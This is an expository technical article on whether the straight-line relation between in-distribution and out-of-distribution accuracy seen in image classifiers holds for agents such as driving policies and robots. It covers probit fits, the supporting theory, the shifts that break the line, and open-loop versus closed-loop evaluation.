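# Why the straight-line relation between familiar and new test conditions may not carry over from classifiers to agents

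## Predicting how classifiers and agents perform in new conditions

Developers usually test a machine-learning system on data much like its training data, then use it in different conditions. For example, a tumor detector may be used in a hospital with different scanners, or a robot may be moved from a laboratory to someone's kitchen. Developers therefore want to know how well a system's score in familiar conditions predicts its score in new ones.

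Between 2019 and 2021, researchers studying image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of categories, found that accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on new data almost perfectly. Across many models, the two accuracies fell along a straight line. Agents, such as robots, game players and language models that operate software tools, act over many steps, and each action changes what they face next. The classifier result doesn't guarantee that their scores in familiar and new conditions follow the same pattern.

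Data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different source. The difference between the sources is the distribution shift. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses wildlife cameras as one of several image examples. A classifier learns to name the animal in photographs from one set of cameras. New photographs from those cameras are ID, while photographs from cameras in other places, with a different angle, light and background, are OOD.

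For a robot, the data are situations in which it must act. In *When Absolute State Fails* (2026), a robot had to stand bottles on a shelf. Shelf positions and bottle types from the training data counted as ID, and unseen positions and bottles as OOD. Each attempt earned up to four points, one each for grasping the bottle, turning it upright, setting it on the shelf and letting go without toppling it. The experimenters stopped the robot after five minutes.

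### Accuracy on the line

The finding came from a replication. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) built new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original methods as closely as possible. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed. On ImageNet, the widely used ResNet-152 dropped from 78.3% to 67.0% and stayed in 21st place, while the much older AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th.

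Miller and colleagues then tested how far this regularity extended. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor lookup to modern neural networks, and varied the architecture, training time, amount of data and training settings. They plotted each model as a dot, with its accuracy on an ID test set on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on an OOD test set on the vertical. The dots fell on a line below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal, so models lost a predictable amount of accuracy on the new data. Older theory only bounded the distance from the diagonal, so for a large shift it allowed the dots to fall anywhere in a wide band.

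Both axes of that plot use the probit scale. A probit axis replaces an accuracy $p$ by $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The effect is to stretch the ends: going from 50% to 59% covers 0.23 units, while going from 90% to 99% covers more than 1. The stretching matters because accuracy cannot leave the range from 0 to 100%, and a straight line on raw percentages sooner or later does. Recht and colleagues fitted such a line to their CIFAR-10 results (new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%), and it assigns a negative accuracy to any model that scored below 43% on the original test. On the probit scale the relation is

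$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = u \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + v,$$

with one slope $u$ and one offset $v$ for all the models.

From the 2019 ImageNet results, we can draw a line through just two models, AlexNet and ResNet-152, and use it to predict how others score on the new test. For the best model on the original test, which scored 82.9%, the line predicts 72.6% on the new one; Recht and colleagues measured 72.2%. For Fisher vectors, a technique that predates deep learning and scored 35.1% on the original test, it predicts about 25%, and the measured score was 24.1%.

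The usual summary of such a fit is R², which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of the variation in one quantity that a line fitted on another explains. Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.997 across 1,060 models for the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, a later re-collection of the same kind of images. It is 0.996 across 219 models for the shift from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, the 2019 replication, and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. An R² of 0.997 leaves 0.3% of the variation to be explained by anything else about a model. But R² also depends on how widely the scores are spread. The same misses around the line give a lower R² when the models score about alike, so a figure from 219 models ranging from poor to excellent is a generous benchmark for later comparisons.

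Rank correlation (Spearman's rho) is a looser measure than a straight-line R² because it depends only on how well one score reproduces the ordering given by another. It ranges from −1 to 1. A relation that always rises but curves has a rank correlation of 1 and a straight-line R² below 1.

The straight-line relation was found for particular classifiers and particular shifts, and later work has narrowed its scope. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a wildlife-camera benchmark on which in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy had a correlation of 0.89. They found a subset of the OOD images on which the correlation was −0.77, so models with higher ID accuracy tended to do worse on those images. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*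 argues that the line appears on many popular test sets because they leave out the shifts that would break it.

### A car keeping its lane

Miller and colleagues opened their paper with the examples of a kitchen robot that should work in different homes and autonomous vehicles that should drive in different cities. But they measured single predictions, each a label for a photograph or the pose of an object. A car makes hundreds of predictions in a row, and each one affects what its camera sees next.

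In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a two-seat electric car to follow its lane along 250 meters of private road. This simple example illustrates the basic terms of control. The *state* is the car's situation at one moment, represented here by the image from a single forward camera, the speed and the steering angle. The *action* is a new steering angle and a target speed. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, here a neural network.

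An *episode* is one complete run. Each episode began with the car in its lane and ended early if the safety driver had to take over. The *horizon* is the number of steps in an episode. At the car's speed limit of 10 km/h, driving the road takes a minute and a half, so a policy that chose ten actions a second would have a horizon of about 900 steps.

The agent receives a reward at each step, and the *return* is the total over the episode. Kendall and colleagues rewarded forward speed and ended the episode at a takeover, so the return is roughly the distance the car drives on its own. A policy that drove straight ahead went 22.7 meters between takeovers. The best policy they trained drove the whole road without a takeover after 11 training episodes. The *success rate* is a cruder measure. It is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task, which here means reaching the end of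 the road. For this car, the training road is ID. A road with different markings or a wet surface would be OOD, because the car trained on neither.

In an *open-loop* test of such a policy, the tester plays back a recording of a human drive and compares the policy's action at each frame with the human's. The recorded car stays in its lane whatever action the policy chooses. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that such a test cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them, because the policy's actions never change a later state. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy drives. If it drifts half a meter to the left, the next image comes from half a meter to the left, and the policy has to choose its next action from there.

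The two tests therefore score the policy on different states. A policy's *state distribution* is how often each state comes up when that policy is acting. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop evaluation scores a policy under the expert's state distribution, and closed-loop evaluation scores it under the policy's own. This complication does not arise for a classifier, because its answer about one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next.

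### Three plots that look alike

The car has at least three possible scatter plots, compared with one obvious choice for a classifier, so people arguing about "the line" for agents can switch from one plot to another without anyone noticing.

1. *The per-step plot.* The horizontal axis is the share of correct single actions on recordings from familiar roads, and the vertical axis is the same share on recordings from unfamiliar roads.
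2. *The open-to-closed plot.* The horizontal axis is the score on recordings, and the vertical axis is the return when the policy drives. Both can come from the same roads, with no shift in the roads at all.
3. *The return plot.* The horizontal axis is the return when the policy drives on familiar roads, and the vertical axis is its return on unfamiliar ones.

Only the return plot is the agent's equivalent of the classifier's line, because it compares how well the system does its actual job in two settings. The per-step plot is a classifier's plot made from driving footage, and it could be perfectly straight even if the cars drove off the road.

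If the horizon shrinks to a single step, the difference disappears: one correct action is then a successful episode, the per-step plot becomes the return plot, and recorded and live scores agree. With a longer horizon, getting from a per-step line to a return plot takes extra assumptions. Write $s$ for the score on recordings and $R$ for the return. Suppose that $s$ fixed the return exactly on familiar roads, $R_{\text{ID}} = h(s_{\text{ID}})$, and also on unfamiliar ones, $R_{\text{OOD}} = k(s_{\text{OOD}})$, and that the classifier's line $\ell$ connected the two recorded scores. Then, as long as $h$ can be inverted,

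$$R_{\text{OOD}} = k(\ell(h^{-1}(R_{\text{ID}}))).$$

The ID return would predict the OOD return exactly, but that relation need not be a straight line, on the probit scale or any other. If the score on recordings doesn't determine the return in one or both settings, the prediction may not be exact either.

In driving, how well a score on recorded data predicts an agent's return depends heavily on the score. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found a rank correlation of only −0.36 across seven systems between the planned path's distance from the human driver's path and the closed-loop driving score. A good error measure would have a correlation near −1. A newer recorded-data score, which ignores that distance and grades the planned path on criteria such as collisions, staying on the road and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 across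 eight systems. Both correlations come from small samples.

*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) provides the data for both axes of the return plot. It tested fourteen robot policies in closed loop on 8,000 pairs of cases, with one case in each pair left unchanged and the other altered while the robot was working. All fourteen succeeded less often in the altered cases. MolmoAct2's success rate fell from 80.3% to 66.9%, and π0.5's fell from 79.7% to 65.7%. So far this resembles a classifier's plot, with points below the diagonal and two nearly equal policies close together.

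SmolVLA shows why the whole plot is more useful than the size of the drop. Its drop was the smallest of all, but it had little room to fall because it succeeded in only 26.1% of the unaltered cases. The alteration broke 56.1% of those successes, so the small drop is not evidence of robustness.

### Change of shape and scatter

A return plot can depart from the classifier's line in two ways, with very different consequences for prediction. The first is a *change of shape*, in which the agents' dots form a thin curve. For example, every agent with a success rate below 60% on familiar tasks might fail almost completely on unfamiliar ones, while above 60% the success rates on unfamiliar tasks climb steeply. The second is *scatter*, in which the dots form a cloud. For example, agents with a success rate of 80% on familiar tasks might have anything from 20% to 75% on unfamiliar ones, with the same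 spread among agents at 70% and at 90%.

In symbols, with $x$ for an agent's ID score and $y$ for its OOD score,

$$y = g(x) + \varepsilon.$$

The function $g$ is the relation between ID and OOD scores that all the agents share, and $\varepsilon$ is each agent's deviation from it. For the classifiers on the line, $g$ is straight on the probit scale and $\varepsilon$ is tiny. For agents, the line could fail because $g$ has a different shape or because $\varepsilon$ is large. If $g$ is curved but $\varepsilon$ is small, researchers can measure a modest number of agents in both settings, draw the curve, and use it to predict a new agent's OOD score from its ID score. Rescaling the axes doesn't fix a large $\varepsilon$, so in that case they need to know more about the agent or test it in the new conditions.

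Both curves and scatter already occur with classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several data sets in which a minority group was rare, for example pictures where cats were mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, then tested them on an even mix. The dots formed a clear curve with little scatter, which they call a moon shape. Miller and colleagues found wide scatter on tissue slides when the OOD images came from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's slides. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), changing only the training hyperparameters produced models with similar ID accuracy but drastically different OOD performance.

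Results in *MolmoSpaces* (2026) hint at what scatter would look like for agents. Two related robot policies, π0 and π0.5, had success rates within 1% of each other on a picking task when the instruction used verbs common in their training data, but the gap was 14% with less common wording. Two policies are too few to establish a pattern of scatter.

R² and rank correlation together help distinguish a curved relation from scatter. The R² of a straight line falls in both cases. Rank correlation stays near 1 for a curve that keeps rising but falls when there is scatter, so a low R² with a high rank correlation points to a change of shape. Neither statistic separates real differences between agents from measurement noise. Recht and colleagues had 10,000 new ImageNet images, enough to measure a classifier's accuracy to within about one percentage point. A success rate near 70% measured over 50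 episodes has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way, which can make a linear relation look like scatter.

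## Why classifiers fall on a line, and when they do not

The definition of accuracy does not require classifiers to fall on a line. Two classifiers could each label 90% of familiar images correctly but fail on completely different ones, and a change of conditions could then sharply reduce the accuracy of one but not the other. The two main explanations for why this rarely happened in the image experiments are based on the geometry of the data and on the mistakes that models share.

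### A line from two clouds of points

Miller and colleagues analyzed a problem with two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, such as the brightness of $d$ pixels. Inputs of class $+1$ scatter around a mean $\mu$ and inputs of class $-1$ around $-\mu$, with normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate:

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

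The classifier is linear. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results to get $\theta \cdot x$, and answers with the sign of the sum. It is right when $y(\theta \cdot x)$ is positive. That quantity is itself normal, with mean $\theta \cdot \mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert$, where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. The ratio of the two is the classifier's margin,

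$$m = \frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert},$$

which counts how many standard deviations separate a typical input from a wrong answer. A normal variable with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1 is positive with probability $\Phi(m)$, so $\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = \Phi(m)$. On the probit scale, accuracy is simply the margin.

The shift changes the class mean to $\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$ and the noise to $\sigma' = \gamma\sigma$. An $\alpha$ below 1 moves the classes closer together, and a $\gamma$ above 1 makes the inputs noisier. $\Delta$ is a direction picked at random, and $\beta$ is the distance the mean moves along it. Repeating the calculation with the new values gives

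$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\cdot\Delta.$$

The first term is the line. Its slope, $\alpha/\gamma$, depends only on the shift, so every classifier gets the same one. The second term is the individual classifier's deviation, and it depends on how far the random direction happens to point along that classifier's weights. In a plane, two random directions often point roughly the same way. In $d$ dimensions they are nearly perpendicular, and the overlap is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The theorem of Miller and colleagues turns this into a bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the deviation is no larger than

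$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

When $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, the margin of a classifier with 97.7% ID accuracy shrinks from 2 to 1.4, so its OOD accuracy is $\Phi(1.4) = 91.9\%$. The margin of a classifier with 84.1% ID accuracy shrinks from 1 to 0.7, so its OOD accuracy is 75.8%. Both lose 30% of their margin, but the first loses 5.8 percentage points of accuracy and the second loses 8.3.

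Miller and colleagues simulated this case with $d = 100{,}000$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\sigma \approx 0.032$. The typical deviation is then 0.05 on the probit scale, so the better classifier would usually score between 91.1% and 92.6%. With the same noise but 1,000 dimensions, the typical deviation would be 0.5, and the classifier could easily score from 82% to 97%.

In this simulation, the class means move about 16 noise standard deviations in the random direction, so anyone who knew that direction could easily tell old inputs from new ones. The older bounds would allow almost any OOD accuracy for a shift this large. The classifiers still fall on a line because the shift is nearly perpendicular to the weights of every classifier.

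The theorem also extends to many classifiers at once, with an only somewhat looser bound. With 95% confidence, the bound in this simulation is 0.14 for one classifier and 0.23 for a thousand together. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but the nearest-neighbor and random-forest models in the simulation followed the same line.

### Models that fail on the same images

Real photographs don't form two normally distributed clusters. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) instead assumes that when a weaker model gets an image right, a stronger model almost always does too. Mania and Sra call the chance that the weaker model is right and the stronger one is wrong the dominance probability. If it is zero for every pair of models, the models are *ordered*.

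Suppose three ordered models score 60%, 70% and 80% on familiar data. All three get the same 60% of the images right, only the better two get the next 10%, only the best gets another 10%, and none gets the last 20%. On new data, these four layers of images change size. The gap in score between the first and second models is the size of the second layer, and the gap between the second and third is the size of the third layer. The three points stay on a straight line exactly when those two layers grow or shrink in the same proportion.

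Order alone doesn't guarantee a straight line. In one of Mania and Sra's examples, the second layer grows from 10% to 40% while the third vanishes, so the models score 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle one is 20 points off the line through the other two. The distributions must also be close, meaning that no layer changes size too much. For ImageNet and its 2019 replication, Mania and Sra checked 274,560 such groups of images, defined by which of three models got them right. A group with share $p$ of the old images always had a share between $0.69p - 0.005$ and $1.38p + 0.008$ of the new ones. Within those limits, an ordered middle model at 70% can be at most 5.5 points off the line.

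Closeness alone isn't enough either. If the same three models made their mistakes independently, a shift within the same limits could give them accuracies of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. The middle model would then rank last and fall 16.3 points off the line.

Real ImageNet models lie much nearer to the ordered case. Across 66 of them, every dominance probability was below 0.09 and 76% were below 0.05. For dominance probabilities up to 0.05, Mania and Sra could guarantee only that some line passes within 4.2 points of the three models, whereas the actual probit line missed no model by more than about 1 point. A line with one bend on ordinary percentage axes fitted almost as well as the probit line, so the evidence for the probit scale in particular is weaker than the evidence for a smooth, shared relation.

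Recht and colleagues proposed a related model in 2019, in which a single number describes each image's hardness and another describes each classifier's skill. A classifier with skill $s$ labels an image of hardness $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, and hardness is normally distributed with mean $h$ and standard deviation $t$. The classifier's accuracy is then $\Phi\big((s-h)/\sqrt{1+t^2}\big)$. A new test set changes $h$ and $t$, but probit accuracy is still a straight-line function of $s$ on each set, so the two probit accuracies also fall on a line. This works only if one number captures everything about a classifier that affects its accuracy on either set.

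Neither account predicts which real shifts will show a line. Mania and Sra also left open whether models are so similar because of their training data, their design or something else.

### Agreement on the line

Checking for a line normally requires correct labels for the new data, which are often expensive. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to check neural networks without those labels. They measured the agreement between two models, which is the share of inputs on which both give the same answer, right or wrong, and plotted ID agreement against OOD agreement for pairs of networks. Where accuracy fell on a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and offset. On CIFAR-10.1, the new test set that Recht and colleagues built for CIFAR-10, the accuracy line had slope 0.842 and offset −0.216, and the agreement line had slope 0.857 and offset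 −0.205. Where accuracy was scattered, so was agreement. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, R² was 0.263 for accuracy and 0.226 for agreement.

The Gaussian model's line maps chance accuracy to chance accuracy, and the line fitted to the real CIFAR-10.1 data does so almost exactly. The model has two classes, so a guesser scores 50% on both tests. That is 0 on the probit scale, so the line has no offset. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a guesser scores 10%. The fitted line has an offset and maps 10% to 9.8%.

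A tester can predict OOD accuracy without labels by fitting the agreement line and applying its slope and offset to each model's ID accuracy. A refined version, which also uses each model's own OOD agreement, had an average error of 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 2.1 on ImageNet-V2. The error rose to about 5 points on Camelyon17 and the wildlife cameras, where the poor linear fit was visible in the agreement plot. The agreement and accuracy lines had matching slopes only for neural networks. Other model families could share the accuracy line but have a different agreement line.

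*Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) explains part of this with the same two clouds. If a shift only rescales the mean and the noise, every linear classifier lies exactly on the accuracy line, because the random term is gone. Agreement between two models depends on both their margins and the similarity of their weight vectors, and it follows the accuracy line only if the models are sufficiently dissimilar. The range of similarity for which this holds narrows as the shift gets larger. When a few directions account for most of the variation in the data, similarity varies widely between pairs of models, which also makes agreement less likely to follow the line.

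They also proved a lower bound on the worst deviation in agreement that grows with the worst deviation in accuracy, so a clean agreement line is unlikely to appear when accuracy is scattered. However, accuracy can follow a line more closely than agreement does. They trained linear classifiers on features from OpenCLIP, an open model trained on captioned web images, and tested them on 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10. For six corruptions, the accuracies lined up well but the agreements less so. Under Gaussian noise, the R² was 0.93 for accuracy and 0.78 for agreement.

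### Shifts that break the line

Miller and colleagues found that Gaussian noise could weaken the linear relation among models trained on CIFAR-10. When they added independent noise of equal variance to every pixel, the R² of the linear fit was only 0.44. It was 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, meaning the same variance at each pixel and the same correlations between pixels.

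The Gaussian model accounts for the difference. Let the original noise have covariance $\Sigma$ instead of being equal in all directions, and let the shift add equal noise of variance $s^2$. A classifier's probit accuracy then falls by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{s^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}},$$

which depends on $\theta$, so there is no longer one slope for all classifiers. In one simulation, Miller and colleagues gave most directions a variance of 0.5 and a few a variance of 0.005, then added 0.125 to all of them. Consider two classifiers with 84.1% ID accuracy. If the first relies only on the noisy directions, its variance rises by a quarter and its accuracy falls to about 81%. If the second relies only on the quiet ones, its variance rises 26-fold and its accuracy falls to about 58%. Noise with the covariance of the data would multiply both variances by the same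 factor and restore the line.

Camelyon17 is harder to explain. The overall R² is 0.40, and averaging each model over ten training runs left it at 0.39, so luck in training alone doesn't explain the weak fit. Randomly changing the colors of training images, to imitate how hospitals stain tissue differently, raised R² to 0.77, and averaging over runs as well raised it to 0.95. But all of those models had high ID accuracy, so it is unclear whether weaker models would follow the same trend.

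Part of the problem may be that the test images are not separate examples. The images from the new hospital come from only ten slides, and patches from one slide look alike. Miller and colleagues imitated this by building test sets of 10,000 airplane and cat pictures from altered copies of a smaller set of originals. The linear fit was very poor with one or two originals per class and much better with 100 or 500. Repetition in the training set mattered much less, and the R² was still 0.89 with two originals per class. Overlap between training and test data can also distort the ID scores on the horizontal axis. In an earlier version of the wildlife data, some ID test photographs came from the same bursts as training photographs. The ID scores of fine-tuned models clustered near the top of the range, while their OOD scores varied widely.

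Pretrained models, which learn from a broad collection of data before training on the task, sometimes follow a different line. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on the task stayed on the ordinary line for CIFAR-10 and satellite images, but had their own line for wildlife cameras. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 with no further training formed another line, closer to the diagonal. In the Gaussian model, extra data can carry information about the shift $\Delta$, so the weights are no longer independent of it. A plot that mixes pretrained models with models trained only on the task would look scattered even if each group followed its own line, so it helps to know what data each model learned from.

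A shift chosen with knowledge of the model does the most damage. If $\Delta$ points directly against a classifier's weights, high dimension gives no protection. Miller and colleagues simulated this with a vector only 3% as long as the random one, and the deviation was still about 0.47 on the probit scale, enough to lower the 97.7% classifier's accuracy to about 82% instead of 92%. Adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to fool a particular network, are a practical case of such a shift. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks get 0 to 10% of these images right under a standard attack, while a network trained to resist them can get about 65% right and still score 91% on unaltered images.

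Miller and colleagues also described a classifier that falls off the probit line under any shift. It answers normally half the time and guesses the other half. A two-class classifier that scored 97.7% ID and 91.9% OOD before this change would score 73.9% and 71.0% after it, while the line with slope 0.7 would predict 67.3% OOD. Mixtures of a good model and a guesser lie on a straight line on ordinary percentage axes, which becomes a curve on probit axes. Few people would build such a classifier on purpose, but it shows that whether results form a straight line on probit axes depends on the kind of errors classifiers make.

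### Whether the benchmarks are representative

The exceptions make it unclear how common the line is on shifts that matter in practice. The line is reassuring partly because it suggests that models seldom rely on spurious correlations, patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on photos of cows on grass and camels on sand, which can learn to identify the animal by the ground.

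Suppose the animal's shape and the background are two features, each with a class mean of ±1 and noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses shape alone scores 84.1% whatever happens to the background. A classifier that weights both equally has a margin of $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ and scores 92.1% on familiar data. If the cows are then shown on sand and the camels on grass, the two features cancel and the margin falls to 0. Accuracy falls to 50%, so the classifier that did better on familiar data does worse on the new data. If the background signal were only halved, the classifier using both features would still win, 85.6% to 84.1%. The theorem doesn't apply to the reversal, because the data move along a direction that the classifier learned to use.

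*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives a matching condition, that a test reveals reliance on such patterns when they reverse, or weaken enough, in the new data. Benchmarks with this reversal do not show a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Most popular benchmarks leave out such shifts, and *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change which patterns hold.

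Salaudeen and colleagues, who found the negative correlation within the wildlife-camera images, also searched other standard benchmarks. They found subsets on which models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, and these subsets sometimes made up more than half of the OOD images. Because their method searches for images on which the better models fail, finding a few is weak evidence of a real pattern. The size of the subsets and the recognizable features their images share are better evidence that the average hides one.

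Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and nuisance features (inputs that carry no useful information about the label) together are also enough to destroy the line, and can even make the correlation negative.

The benchmarks therefore support the straight-line relation for the kinds of shift they contain, which are mostly re-collected images, later years and new places. They are weak evidence about shifts that reverse a pattern the models have learned.

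### What the line depends on

The theorem and the experiments support the line under the following conditions, several of which an agent can violate simply by acting.

1. Every model faces the same test data. The theorem assumes this: the two distributions stay the same whichever classifier is being tested. The experiments satisfied it automatically.
2. The score averages separately judged examples. The theorem assumes this too, since its accuracy is the chance of a correct answer on one fresh input. Most of the experiments satisfied it, with Camelyon17 a doubtful case.
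3. The shift is unrelated to the model. The theorem states this explicitly, and also requires many dimensions and noise that changes by the same factor in every direction. The experiments never guaranteed it, but re-collected test sets seem to have come close.
4. All models learned from the same data. The theorem doesn't need this, as long as no model has learned anything about the random direction of the shift. Most of the experiments satisfied it, and some pretrained models left the line.
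5. The score has a known scale, and testers measure it precisely. In the theorem the probit scale follows from the normal noise, and the accuracies are exact. In the experiments researchers adopted the scale because it fitted well, and they usually had thousands of test images per model.

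## An agent's actions decide which states it meets

Every classifier in the image experiments labeled the same test photographs, which is the most basic condition behind the straight line. Two driving policies that start at the same spot on the same road soon see different images, so they don't meet this condition and their scores come partly from different tests.

### The performance difference lemma

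Write $d_t^\pi(s)$ for the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ of an episode. Averaging over the $H$ steps of the episode gives the policy's state distribution,

$$d^\pi(s) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} d_t^\pi(s).$$

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proved an identity, now called the performance difference lemma, that connects these states to the return. Its version covers tasks without a fixed end, in which later rewards count for less. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives the version for episodes of fixed length.

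Take an expert $e$ and a policy $\pi$ under test. Let $V_t^e(s)$ be the average reward the expert would still collect from state $s$ at step $t$. Let $Q_t^e(s,a)$ be the average reward if the agent first took action $a$ and the expert then took over. The difference, $c_t(s,a) = V_t^e(s) - Q_t^e(s,a)$, is the cost of the action, meaning what it loses even if the expert does everything afterward. With $R$ for the average return and $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the policy chooses $a$ in $s$, the lemma is

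$$R(e) - R(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_s d_t^\pi(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,c_t(s,a).$$

We can see why by tracking a total through one episode of $\pi$. At every step, the total is the reward collected so far plus the reward the expert would collect from there. It starts, on average, at the expert's return and ends at the return $\pi$ earned. Each action lowers the total by its cost, on average, so the gap between the two returns is the sum of the costs.

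The sum runs over the states $\pi$ visits. An open-loop test runs over the frames the expert visited, and it usually counts mismatched actions instead of adding up how much each one reduces performance. Kakade and Langford pointed out a similar mismatch in training, where a policy may have little left to improve in the states it visits while large improvements remain in the states an optimal policy would visit.

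### Two policies that match the expert on 95% of frames

Suppose the 250-meter lane-keeping road takes 900 frames to drive, and two policies each match the expert on 855 of the recorded frames. A car leaves the lane when it is 1 meter off center, and each wrong action moves it 10 centimeters sideways.

The wobbling policy makes its 45 errors at random moments, to the left or right with equal chance. After each error, the next action is almost always correct and brings the car back to the center. Leaving the lane would take ten errors in a row in the same direction, which in practice never happens, so this policy drives all 250 meters.

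The drifting policy makes all 45 errors in one bend halfway along the road, where it always steers too far left. After the first error the car is still in the bend, so the policy makes the same error again. The tenth error takes the car out of the lane, about 128 meters from the start.

The lemma explains the difference. None of the wobbling policy's errors loses any distance, because an expert who took over with the car 10 centimeters off center would still reach the end of the road. The drifting policy's first nine errors lose no distance either, but the tenth loses the remaining 122 meters. On the recording, however, the car is always at the center when the policy acts, and no single error from there loses any distance. Even a tester who knew exactly how much distance each action would lose could not tell the two policies apart by averaging those losses over the recorded frames.

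Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) draw the same contrast in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. Errors that are unrelated from one moment to the next may only make a car oscillate slightly around the expert's path, while a steady bias in one direction ends in a crash.

### The shift the environment imposes and the shift the policy causes

An agent's test states can differ from its training states for two reasons. For a driving agent, one is an imposed shift, such as rain, a new town or a different camera, which would be there whoever was driving. The other is the policy's own actions. A policy that learned by copying an expert saw the expert's states in training, but when it drives, its own actions affect which states it reaches, even on the training road.

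A shift imposed from outside can be unrelated to the model, as in the Gaussian theorem, where the shift's direction is random. But a shift that the policy causes depends on the policy's weights, so the theorem does not predict a straight line for it. In the extreme case, an adversary who knows the model chooses the shift to defeat it.

A driving policy's actions are not chosen to make it fail, though. A good policy makes few serious errors and stays near the expert's states, so the shift it causes tends to shrink as it improves. If that were the only effect, weak policies would lose more than strong ones in a regular way, and the dots would form a curve. The dots scatter only if policies that are about equally good by one measure go wrong in different places, like the wobbling and drifting policies on the recording.

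### Driving models on recordings and on the road

Codevilla and colleagues measured how well open-loop error predicts closed-loop driving. They trained 45 networks in CARLA, a driving simulator with two towns, to copy the steering of an automated driver. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of data, from 12 minutes to 80 hours of driving. The networks controlled only the steering, and the automated driver supplied the throttle and brake.

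The open-loop score was the average squared difference between a network's steering and the automated driver's on recorded frames. The closed-loop score was the share of 25 trips the network completed. Both tests used the second town, in weather absent from the training data. The correlation between the two scores had a magnitude of only 0.39, which gives a straight-line R² of about 0.15, compared with 0.98 or more for the best classifier lines. However, Codevilla and colleagues had dropped the half of the models with the worst open-loop scores, which probably lowered the correlation.

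They then kept the same models and error measure but changed the recorded frames. When they added noise to the recorded steering, so that the recording included recoveries from small mistakes, the correlation rose to 0.54. With frames from three cameras, two of them turned 30 degrees to the side, it reached 0.77. A side camera shows roughly the view from a car pointing the wrong way. This is good evidence that the choice of states matters.

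The choice of error measure mattered too. Absolute error had a correlation of 0.61 on the ordinary frames. Classifying the steering as left, straight or right and counting the misclassified frames gave 0.65. Adding up the errors over consecutive frames did not help, although such a sum would separate the wobbling policy from the drifting one. The reason may be that a recording can show a run of errors in the same direction but not what the policy would do once it was off center.

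Two of the networks had similar open-loop errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the comparison on harder roads. They tested 82 models on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometers. The models were variants of one design, with different image networks, inputs and training times. Some drove with 10 to 30% of their units randomly switched off, which widened the range of driving quality. The paper measured closed-loop performance with the Driving Score, the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other infractions.

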